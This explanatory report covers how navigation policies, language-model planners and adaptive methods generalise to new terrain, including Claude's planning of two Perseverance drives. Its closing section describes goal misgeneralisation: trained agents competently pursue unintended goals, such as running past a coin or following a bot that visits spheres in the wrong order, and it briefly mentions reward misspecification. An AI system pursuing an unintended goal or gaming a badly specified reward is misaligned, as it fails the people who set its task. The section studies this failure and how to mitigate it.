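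The success rates aren't comparable either. On the pavements, a robot succeeded if it came within 10 metres of its checkpoint, which is 40% of the length of the average UrbanVerse route. The intervention rates are also hard to compare. The UrbanVerse policy completed a 337-metre drive with two interventions, or about 0.59 per 100 metres, compared with 0.86 for the pavement policy. But that was a single drive with GPS waypoints every 10 metres, while the pavement robots had to find their own way between checkpoints 30 to 90 metres apart.

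There appears to be no comparable collection of driving data for regolith, the loose dust and broken rock that covers the Moon. Only a handful of rovers have driven on Mars, each in a single region. If variety of location matters as much on regolith as it does on pavements, more hours in the same region would add little. Simulation will have to supply most of the variety, and UrbanVerse suggests that copying real layouts could work better than inventing them. Images could provide the rocks and slopes for a simulation, but they don't show how far a wheel will sink, as Perseverance's trouble at Summerland Trail showed.

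## Can general-purpose language models plan for rovers instead?

Researchers developed the policies described so far for one kind of robot or task, then tried to broaden them. A large language model, trained on an enormous amount of text and often images, can already attempt almost any task that people describe to it. Engineers can give it a rover's problem and ask for a plan without training it to drive, and JPL has tried this on Mars.

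### Two drives in December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, had planned. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds details of how Claude did it. Together, the two accounts describe these steps:

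1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed images from a camera orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then critiqued the result and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier Mars mission.
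5. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made some changes.
6. Perseverance received the commands and drove, with AutoNav steering it around obstacles between waypoints.

Anthropic describes the drivers' changes to Claude's route as minor and gives one example. The route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude did not have, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. JPL states in its release that Claude used the same images and data as human planners and that the route needed no input from them, but if Anthropic's account is right, neither statement is quite accurate.

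Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail. If half of all such drives failed, two in a row would still succeed a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail, JPL would need about 300 successes in a row, assuming the drives were independent and equally hard.

Even 300 successes would measure the reliability of the whole process, including the simulation, the human review and AutoNav. Judging Claude's own contribution would require knowing how often the engineers had to change its routes, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Neither account gives this information or compares Claude's routes with human ones over the same ground. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time.

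The demonstration is still an impressive case of generalisation. Anthropic describes Claude as the same model people use to draft emails, so the engineers adapted it to Mars by supplying information rather than training a new policy. But they had a lot of information to draw on, whereas a new site may have no driving data, and orbital images don't show the inside of a mine.

### Judging ground by its appearance

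Ku and colleagues use a general model at a lower level, to assess terrain. Their system, OWLS, gives a vision-language model a description of drivable terrain, and the model scores how well each pixel of a single camera image matches it. OWLS projects these scores onto the ground and adjusts them for the particular rover, producing a map of how fast the rover should go at each point. A conventional planner then finds the quickest path across the map. The team ran OWLS on a physical rover, indoors and off-road, without training it on labelled terrain.

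This approach assumes that ground which looks like loose sand will behave like it. It often does, but it did not at Summerland Trail, where recognising more kinds of terrain would probably not have helped.

### A logic puzzle called Rover

Perseverance also has to put its drives, samples and transmissions in a workable order. Computer scientists study this kind of planning with logic puzzles, including a standard one called Rover or Rovers. It has waypoints, soil and rock samples, cameras and radio messages, but no terrain. The rovers can't slip or sink, so a good score isn't evidence that a planner can drive. The puzzle resembles the work of Perseverance's Onboard Planner more than that of AutoNav.

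Each puzzle has a domain, which lists the possible actions and the conditions for taking them, and a task, which gives the starting situation and the goal. Suppose the goal is to transmit soil data from waypoint 7. A rover can collect the soil only at waypoint 7 and can transmit the data only after collecting the soil, so a valid plan is to drive there, collect the soil and transmit the data. Real tasks have many more objects and conditions. A program called VAL checks whether each action in a plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

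Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate valid plans for 40,000 tasks from ten such domains. On new tasks from the same domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, ranging from 16% in one domain to 100% in some others. They then gave it 250 tasks each from Rover and Briefcase, two domains it had not been trained on, and it produced no valid plans.

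The team also tried reinforcement learning, with VAL's verdict as the reward. The model wrote three plans for each task, and training made the higher-scoring plans more likely. The rewards were:

- +1 for a valid plan that reached the goal
- +0.1 for a plan that followed the rules but missed the goal
- −0.1 for a plan that broke the conditions for an action
- 0 for syntax errors and other failures

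This kind of training teaches the model little if all three plans fail in the same way. The original model almost never earned a useful reward, so the team first trained it to imitate plans and then switched to reinforcement learning. The trained model produced valid plans for 78.1% of the tasks in its training domains but again for none in Rover or Briefcase.

Most of the failed plans had correct syntax but went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Relatively few broke the conditions for an action. The model trained only by imitation also produced aimless plans, so the reward of 0.1 for following the rules doesn't fully explain them.

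The models' success also depended heavily on how the puzzles were written. When Belcamino and colleagues removed step numbers and brackets from the plans used in imitation training, the success rate on a block-stacking domain fell from 90% to 4%. Unstable training may explain part of that drop, since the original version's score on the same domain went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% as training continued.

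The model's failure on all 250 Rover tasks is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model that could solve even 1.2% of such tasks would have had only about a 5% chance of failing every one. But the result comes from one small model trained on ten domains, and Belcamino and colleagues limit their conclusion to that setting. They suggest that planning skills might transfer if the model were larger or trained on a wider range of domains.

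### Larger models on the same puzzle

Much larger models can solve some Rovers tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 45 new tasks for each of eight domains and gave each model one attempt per task, with no tools. They compared the models with classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions. In a second test, they replaced every name in the puzzles with a random string. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

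| | All domains (of 360) | Rovers (of 45) | Rovers with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 34 | 34 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 28 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 14 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks overall than any of the classical planners, but on Rovers it solved fewer than half as many as LAMA. This was the classical planners' widest lead in any domain.

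A score of 16 out of 45 is still much better than the small model's zero, especially since these tasks were probably far harder. They had up to 29 rovers, and LAMA's longest plan took 1,194 steps. Belcamino and colleagues limited their model's answers to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for a plan that long.

Gemini's Rovers score probably doesn't come from memorisation, although the puzzle is public and may have been in the larger models' training data. Gemini solved only one fewer Rovers task when the names were replaced with random ones, and its written reasoning never identified the puzzle as Rovers, although it identified some of the other domains.

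The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 solved none of the Rovers tasks, while the August 2025 version of GPT-5 solved 14. More capable models have come out since Corrêa and colleagues ran their tests, so current models may well solve more than 16.

Hardware requirements are a more lasting problem for a rover. The classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, which is more than a rover can carry. This matters less when the planning happens on Earth, as it did in December 2025, and the rover only receives the finished commands.

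A language model can also produce an invalid plan, and invalid plans are harder to catch on Mars than in a puzzle. VAL can determine for certain whether a Rovers plan works, because the puzzle's rules describe everything that can happen in it. JPL's digital twin can only predict what will happen on real ground, and it could be wrong if the sand is looser than the engineers think.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

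Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model's performance in an environment without helping it much elsewhere. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text-based environments. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft involves crafting items from the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld the model does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested it in all five. These are the changes in score, in points out of 100:

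| Trained in | 3B: same environment | 3B: average of the other four | 7B: same environment | 7B: average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |
| Average | +50.68 | +3.32 | +41.46 | +3.44 |

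On average, less than a tenth of the improvement carried over to the other environments. Training lowered the score in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar test environment, though sometimes by less than a point.

Skills transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on the hard ones by 60.1 points. Skills also transferred between some environments with similar demands. Training in SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, probably because both require searching well.

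BabyAI is the closest of the five environments to robot navigation, and training on it cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to depend on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

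Training in several environments worked better. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.50 in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. The racing-drone policy, by contrast, forgot each track as soon as it began training on the next. The 7B model's scores do not measure generalisation, though, because it had trained in both environments.

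Broad improvement may require far more training environments. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that a model's average score on four tests of tool use increased from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, with the largest improvements between 10 and 500. This fits Belcamino and colleagues' suspicion that ten domains were too few, although Agent-World's environments involve software tools, not puzzles or terrain.

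*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a paper from Meta, found that imitation training before reinforcement learning helps a model keep its existing skills but makes it worse in domains that the imitation data leaves out. This may partly explain why the model trained with VAL's rewards failed at Rover, since it began by imitating plans from other domains. The paper recommends having models reason step by step during reinforcement learning. It also recommends training environments that contain more information, require more complex planning and make small random changes to the state, much like domain randomisation.

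## How much can an agent recover by adapting on site?

Advance training can't cover everything a rover will drive over, so some researchers let the robot adapt after it arrives. It can carry several trained policies and switch to whichever suits the ground. It can keep one model of how it moves and correct it using data from its own driving. Or it can keep its network's weights fixed and use its recent history of observations and rewards as an extra input, a method called in-context reinforcement learning.

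### Switching between stored policies

*Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* concerns a small robot for exploring lava tubes, the caves that flowing lava leaves behind. It quotes these earlier results for three policies, each with 50 attempts per type of ground at reaching a nearby target:

| Policy trained on | Flat ground | Rough ground |
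|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 98%, 5.5 seconds | 76%, 9.6 seconds |
| Rough ground | 98%, 8.3 seconds | 96%, 9.0 seconds |
| Both | 100%, 5.9 seconds | 88%, 10.5 seconds |

The rough-ground specialist alone succeeds 98% of the time on flat ground and 96% on rough. A robot that always switched correctly between it and the flat-ground specialist would have the same success rates and save only about three seconds per trip on flat ground. Compared with the policy trained on both terrains, switching would raise the successes on rough ground from 44 to 48 out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

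The robot has to recognise the type of ground before it can switch. The researchers simulated a cave modelled on a real one in Japan and measured how much the robot's pitch varied as it drove. A clustering program, given no labelled examples, told flat ground from rough with 98.8% accuracy from seven seconds of data (70 steps), and with 61% accuracy from one second.

Seven seconds is longer than the average trip on flat ground. The robot also drove in each area separately, so the test did not include crossing from one to the other, when most of the robot's recent data describes the ground behind it. The orientation readings had no noise, and the team has not yet tested the switching itself.

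A larger problem is that the stored policies may not include a suitable one. *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025) argues that switching works only if the new ground matches a known type, whereas real ground can be a mixture, such as grass with patches of mud.

### Planning with an adjustable model

Ward and colleagues blend several models instead of choosing one. They simulated a wheeled robot on eight surfaces with friction ranging from that of pavement to that of ice, and held back two of the surfaces for testing. They then trained eight networks, $g_1$ to $g_8$, whose weighted sum predicts how the robot will move:

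$$\hat f = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \alpha_j\, g_j$$

The networks stay fixed on new ground. The robot calculates only the eight coefficients $\alpha_j$, choosing the values that best fit its latest movements. After half a second of driving, the blend made better predictions than a single network trained on the same data.

A model like this only predicts motion, so it needs a planner to turn predictions into commands. Ward and colleagues use a sampling-based planner called MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which repeats this cycle:

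1. It takes its current sequence of commands and generates many random variations, 1,000 in this case.
2. The model predicts where each sequence would take the robot.
3. The planner scores each prediction, for example by its distance from the goal and from obstacles.
4. It averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with better scores.
5. The robot carries out only the first command of the result.

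Perseverance's ENav works in a similar cycle, but it doesn't relearn how the rover moves.

If the model is wrong about friction, MPPI will pick commands that work only in its predictions. Ward and colleagues tested this by sending the robot between trees on simulated ice, which was more slippery than any surface in training. Over four trials, the robot had 11 collisions with the single network and none with the blend.

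The blend was still less accurate on ice than on a held-back surface whose friction fell within the training range. It also learns little when the robot drives steadily in a straight line, because that doesn't reveal how the robot slides in a turn. Ward and colleagues varied only friction, so their results don't cover sinking into sand.

### How TERRA corrects its world model

*Explore Where It Matters* applies the same approach to soft ground and a physical rover. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and JPL developed a method called TERRA for ERNEST, the rover with the motorised suspension. They first train policies in simulation and record between 54 and 74 million steps of data, then use this data to train a world model. The model takes the last five seconds of observations and actions, along with a candidate plan for the next five seconds, and predicts what the rover will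 observe if it follows the plan.

On site, an MPPI planner uses the world model to compare over a thousand candidate plans, and the rover acts twice a second. After each action, TERRA compares the model's prediction with what happened and updates the model. It keeps the 1.48 million weights from simulation fixed and adjusts about 328,000 weights in small add-on modules, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A penalty keeps the adjustments small so that a few minutes of driving don't distort what the model learned in simulation.

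The corrections aim to reduce this loss:

$$L = c_1\,\lVert \hat o - o \rVert^2 + c_2\,\lVert \nabla_{o} R \odot (\hat o - o) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat o$ is the predicted next observation and $o$ is the actual one. The $c_1$ term weights all errors equally. In the $c_2$ term, $\nabla_o R$ is the sensitivity of the reward $R$ to each observed quantity, and $\odot$ multiplies each error by the corresponding sensitivity. Errors in quantities that strongly affect the reward therefore count for more.

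The researchers set $c_1$ to 0.04 and $c_2$ to 0.005. The reward gives 50 points for each metre per second of forward speed, and a step lasts half a second, so moving the rover's next position forward by a metre adds 100 points. If the errors are in metres, the squared error in forward position has a weight of

$$0.04 + 0.005 \times 100^2 = 50.04$$

A ground height doesn't enter the reward, so its squared error has a weight of 0.04, about 1,250 times less than that of a quantity that does. Most of the numbers in each observation are ground heights, so without the extra term the model could reduce its loss by predicting them slightly better while still being wrong about whether the rover would move.

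### Looking for useful mistakes

A rover that keeps doing what it already does will not collect much new information. TERRA therefore trains another small network on site, called the loss predictor, to estimate how large $L$ would be under each candidate plan. The planner adds this estimate to the predicted reward:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=t}^{t+T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\left(\hat r_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \hat r_k^{\text{explore}}\right)$$

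The plan is $T = 10$ steps long, and $\gamma = 0.99$. $\hat r_k^{\text{task}}$ is the reward that the world model predicts at step $k$, and $\hat r_k^{\text{explore}}$ is the estimated loss. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the planner favours plans whose outcomes the model is likely to mispredict in ways that affect the reward.

The estimated loss can't exceed 0.8, so the exploration bonus adds at most 0.64 to the reward per step before discounting. That equals the reward for driving 1.3 centimetres per second faster. The bonus should matter most when the rover is barely moving or when several plans have similar predicted progress. It shrinks as the model improves and the estimated loss falls.

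### A slope the rover had not prepared for

The team deliberately left gaps in ERNEST's simulated training. In the No-Slope condition, the rover trained on sand ripples and a step but not on slopes. In the Hard-Ground condition, it trained on slopes with so much grip that it could climb them without using its suspension.

The simulated test was a 20° slope of slippery, soft soil. A trial failed if the rover left the marked area or took longer than two minutes. The rover kept its data and its corrected model from one trial to the next. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and removed parts of TERRA to find out what each contributed:

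| Version | No-Slope: success at trial 5 | No-Slope: energy to first success | Hard-Ground: success at trial 5 | Hard-Ground: energy to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TERRA | 0.91 | 50.3 kJ | 0.89 | 51.6 kJ |
| No exploration bonus | 0.85 | 56.5 kJ | 0.85 | 61.0 kJ |
| No reward weighting | 0.73 | 80.9 kJ | 0.86 | 60.4 kJ |
| Neither | 0.61 | 78.7 kJ | 0.87 | 57.3 kJ |

In the No-Slope condition, the two additions raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. In the Hard-Ground condition they raised it by 2 points, with a standard error of nearly 5, so there is no good evidence that they affected success there. They reduced the energy the rover had used by its first successful climb by about 10%. For a rover that has already practised on slopes, ordinary corrections to the world model seem to be nearly enough.

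Most of the benefit in the No-Slope condition came from the reward weighting, which determines which errors to correct. With the same weighted loss, two of four other exploration methods reached a success rate of 0.88, close to TERRA's 0.91. The other two reached 0.81 and 0.80.

Correcting more of the model made results worse. When the researchers updated the whole dynamics network, success fell to 0.68 and the energy to first success roughly doubled. Five trials last at most ten minutes and supply about 1,200 steps of data, which is very little to retrain a network first trained on tens of millions.

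TERRA did much worse on a harder task. After Hard-Ground training, the rover had to cross ripples in soft soil by lifting a front wheel over the next crest and pulling itself forward, a gait it had never needed before. At the tenth trial, TERRA succeeded on 7 of 25 seeds (0.28). Three of the other exploration methods each succeeded on 4 of 25, and the fourth on none. On-site learning can much more easily adjust a skill the rover nearly has than produce a new one.

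### Failed climbs on the physical rover

The team then built a 15° slope from damp imitation Mars soil and ran TERRA on ERNEST's onboard computer. The damp soil kept its ruts, an effect the simulator doesn't model. After No-Slope training, the rover first reached the top on its fifth trial, and after Hard-Ground training on its third. In its first trial after Hard-Ground training, the rover barely turned its front axle and got stuck, but by the third it was swinging the axle from side to side and crawling uphill.

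This is good evidence that a real rover can learn a useful movement within minutes, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so, because the hardware results show which trial first succeeded in each condition, not the success rate over repeated experiments. The results also come from one task and one vehicle.

ERNEST's earlier controller, trained on soft slopes in simulation, climbed a steeper slope without on-site learning. Training in advance avoids the failed attempts when designers can foresee the problem, but TERRA is more useful for problems they didn't foresee.

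Those failed attempts are the main obstacle to using TERRA on another planet. Some ended with the rover trapped in its own ruts, and on Mars nobody could have pulled it out. The paper cites NASA's rover Spirit, whose mission ended after it became permanently stuck in soft soil. If each failed climb had a 10% chance of trapping the rover for good (an invented figure), the risk of losing it would be 19% after two failures and 34% after four. The energy figures in the table include failed attempts but don't account for the risk of losing the rover.

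The team tested a partial safeguard against tipping over, in which the planner rejected any plan that the world model predicted would tilt the rover sideways by more than 15°. In simulation, violations of this limit fell from 14.2% to 2.4%, with almost no loss of success. Some violations remained, probably because the planner relies on the same model that TERRA is still correcting. A limit on tilt also doesn't prevent a rover from digging itself in.

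TERRA also needs to calculate its reward on site. This is feasible for climbing, since ERNEST can estimate how far it has moved. It would be harder for a task such as searching a collapsed building, where the robot may not be able to measure how well it is doing. The experiments also don't retest the adapted rover on the ground it trained on, so they don't show whether it keeps its old skills.

### Learning with fixed weights

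An in-context agent doesn't change its weights on site. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write its policy as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \quad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_t$ for the current observation and $C_t$ for the context, which can hold past actions, their results and their rewards. (In a contextual Markov decision process, by contrast, "context" means the features of the environment.) If a command to turn left produced a skid a minute ago, that record is part of the network's input now, and it can lead to a gentler turn.

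The network has to learn beforehand how to use such a record. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was an early large-scale demonstration of this. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it by reinforcement learning in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with over $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has its own rules. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. The agent often can't see the rules and has to discover them by experiment.

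During training, the agent had up to six attempts at each task, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next. An agent that used an early attempt to find out the rules could earn more reward later, so training favoured exploration followed by exploitation.

Bauer and colleagues then tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks, scoring it relative to a version that had received further training on those tasks. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks at the first attempt and on 72% after 13 attempts. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, so 13 attempts took a few minutes. On 30 tasks designed by hand, the agent improved at about the same pace as human players.

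Fast learning on site required a lot of training beforehand. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reports that one training run of the Adaptive Agent took five weeks. The new tasks also came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Each had a combination of goal and rules held out from training, but the simulator and the agent's camera and controls were unchanged.

### How new is an unseen task?

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent attempt that covers much more varied problems. It trained one network with 928 million parameters on 209 simulated tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, driving and the heating of buildings. Each training example contains an observation and a shuffled record of other steps from the same task, with their actions and rewards. The network learns by imitation to output the action that an expert policy would take,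 although it can use rewards in its context after training.

The network's actions vary widely when its context is empty, because many tasks could explain the observation, and vary less as the context fills. Polubarov and colleagues compare this to posterior sampling, in which an agent picks one explanation that fits the evidence so far, acts as if it were true, and repeats this as more evidence comes in.

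They held back 46 tasks and scored the network on a scale where random actions get 0% and the expert gets 100%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{network's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random return}}$$

With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, Vintix II scored 102% on unseen driving tasks, 100% on a set of standard control problems, 92% on heating and cooling, and 78% on managing household energy. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains.

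These scores are impressive, but in many domains the "unseen" tasks are variants of the training tasks. The unseen heating tasks use the same types of building in a different climate, and the household energy tasks use months of the year not used in training. For the walking robots, Polubarov and colleagues changed the resistance of the surrounding fluid and raised or lowered gravity by 10%, a much smaller change than the drop of about 83% from Earth's gravity to the Moon's.

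In two domains, the held-back tasks differ more from the training tasks than they do elsewhere. In Meta-World, a robot arm that had practised 45 tasks had to perform five others, such as locking a door and closing a box. In Bi-DexHands, a pair of robot hands faced five new tasks. These are the two domains where Vintix II did clearly worse without demonstrations, so it was weakest at learning by trial and error on the unfamiliar tasks that most required it.

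Even there, the model had already trained on the robot. Vintix II has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions. One Bi-DexHands task had a combination of observations and actions that no training task shared, so the network couldn't attempt it, and Polubarov and colleagues scored it zero. They acknowledge that current models can't transfer to entirely new domains for this reason. A rover with different sensors and motors would have the same problem.

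A high score on a held-out task doesn't prove that the network adapted. If gravity changes by only 10%, a policy that ignores its context might do as well. When Polubarov and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 500 steps to 4,000, the score improved in three domains and stayed about the same in the other seven. Perhaps 500 steps already contained all the useful information, or perhaps the network could perform well with very little. Testing it with misleading demonstrations from another task would help distinguish these explanations.

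### When the ground changes again

Run and Ding add that evidence about the environment can go out of date. More experience helps an agent as long as the task stays the same. But once a rover drives from bedrock onto sand, its record of driving on bedrock may lead it to choose the wrong commands. If it returns to bedrock later, the old record becomes useful again. They argue that average scores on held-back tasks can't show whether an agent can handle such changes, and call for tests that change the environment partway through and measure how quickly the agent recovers.

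Vintix II looks poorly suited to such a test. It was trained on shuffled records, which would not teach it to rely more on recent steps than on old ones. On site, it discards the oldest step only when its context is full, at roughly 4,000 steps. At ERNEST's rate of two actions per second, a rover that drove onto sand with a full context would need more than half an hour to replace all the steps it recorded on bedrock.

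Methods that correct a model have a milder form of the same problem. TERRA stores only its last 600 steps, about five minutes of driving, and always includes the latest steps when it makes a correction. When the researchers removed the requirement to include the latest steps in the No-Slope condition, success at the fifth trial fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) tries to detect changes in driving conditions from a robot's recent movements. The method estimates when the statistical pattern of those movements has changed and labels each pattern. The label is an input to a single motion model, so the robot doesn't need a separate model for every surface. The paper reports safer and more data-efficient driving by a ground vehicle, both in simulation and on real terrain. The method needs no labelled examples of terrain, but like TERRA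 and the blended models, it can respond to new ground only after the robot has started driving on it.

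## Can an agent keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal?

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting even though its training reward was correct. For example, a rover might cross new ground well but drive to the wrong place. On-site learning can help a rover that struggles to cross new ground, but it may do nothing to correct a wrong goal.

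A rover that sinks into sand on the way to its target has the right goal but lacks the capability to reach it. If designers reward a rover for turning its wheels, and it spins them on the spot, the fault lies in the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with a badly specified reward scores highly while doing something unintended, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on.

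*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from navigation. An agent moves around a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and has to discover the right order in which to visit coloured spheres. It earns a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

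When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot around the obstacles and repeatedly lost points, even though its observations included its past rewards. Its competence made the result worse, since standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

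Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour fits some other goal. "Goal" here only describes behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to have a desire or store a goal in its network.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The first experiments designed to demonstrate the problem used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right towards a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The only reward came from reaching the coin, which was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place it could reach.

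The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and moving right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and moving right was probably easier to learn. Training on many levels had taught the agent to handle new obstacles, but it couldn't teach the agent to seek the coin itself, because the coin was in the same place in every training level.

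Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. They counted agents that died or got stuck as failures of capability, and agents that missed the coin but reached the end as having pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents pursued the wrong goal.

The success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper reports that the standard agent didn't seek out the coin, and suggests that its small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

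Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify which wrong goal an agent has learned. PPO's critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This suggested that the agent had learned to go to the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic's values were highest at the wall. The critic's map from the racing-drone study may therefore not accurately show what that policy had learned.

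Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the first probability is higher but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led to the target's old position, and 7% to paths that wandered until they met a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths, and they acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

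### Expected value and regret

Moving the coin in some training levels works if designers realise that its position matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a method that doesn't require designers to guess in advance which wrong goal an agent might learn.

Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on map $\theta$. Ordinary training draws maps from a fixed distribution $\Lambda$ and tries to maximise the expected value:

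$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

The alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a particular map:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any map is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ G(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose a rover gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target, and the target is in the far corner in 99% of the training maps. A policy of going to the corner scores 0.99 on average, and a policy of going to the target scores 1.00. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce either policy. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on the same map. The corner policy has a regret of 1 on any map where the target is elsewhere, while the target policy has no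 regret on any map.

Minimax-regret training with the same tolerance of 0.01 would rule out the corner policy. At a site where the target is never in the corner, that policy would score 0, while any policy that minimax-regret training allowed would score at least 0.99.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument in general. For ordinary training, they show only that it can allow a policy with the wrong goal. Whether training actually produces such a policy depends on what the network learns most easily.

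Minimising regret also works better than maximising the worst score. If the target is walled in on one map, every policy scores 0 there, so good and bad policies have the same worst score. Regret on that map is also 0, so training can concentrate on maps where the policy could have scored higher.

The guarantee applies only to maps that the training system can produce, and only if the reward is correct on them. It also assumes that the policy observes everything relevant about the map, and it is weaker when something is hidden. In the earlier example, the rover faces two tracks on every map, a firm one worth 1 and a soft one worth −2, and can't tell which is which. The minimax-regret choice is to stop, which earns 0 and has a regret of 1 on every map, because the firm track would have earned 1. The guarantee then ensures a score of only about 0, which is little use if the rover has to reach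 a destination.

### Regret-based training in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In each, they varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from an easier one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour:

| Maze | Intended goal | Easier goal | Share needed |
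|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The paper calls its ordinary method domain randomisation, meaning that it draws maps from a fixed distribution, not that it varies friction or delays.

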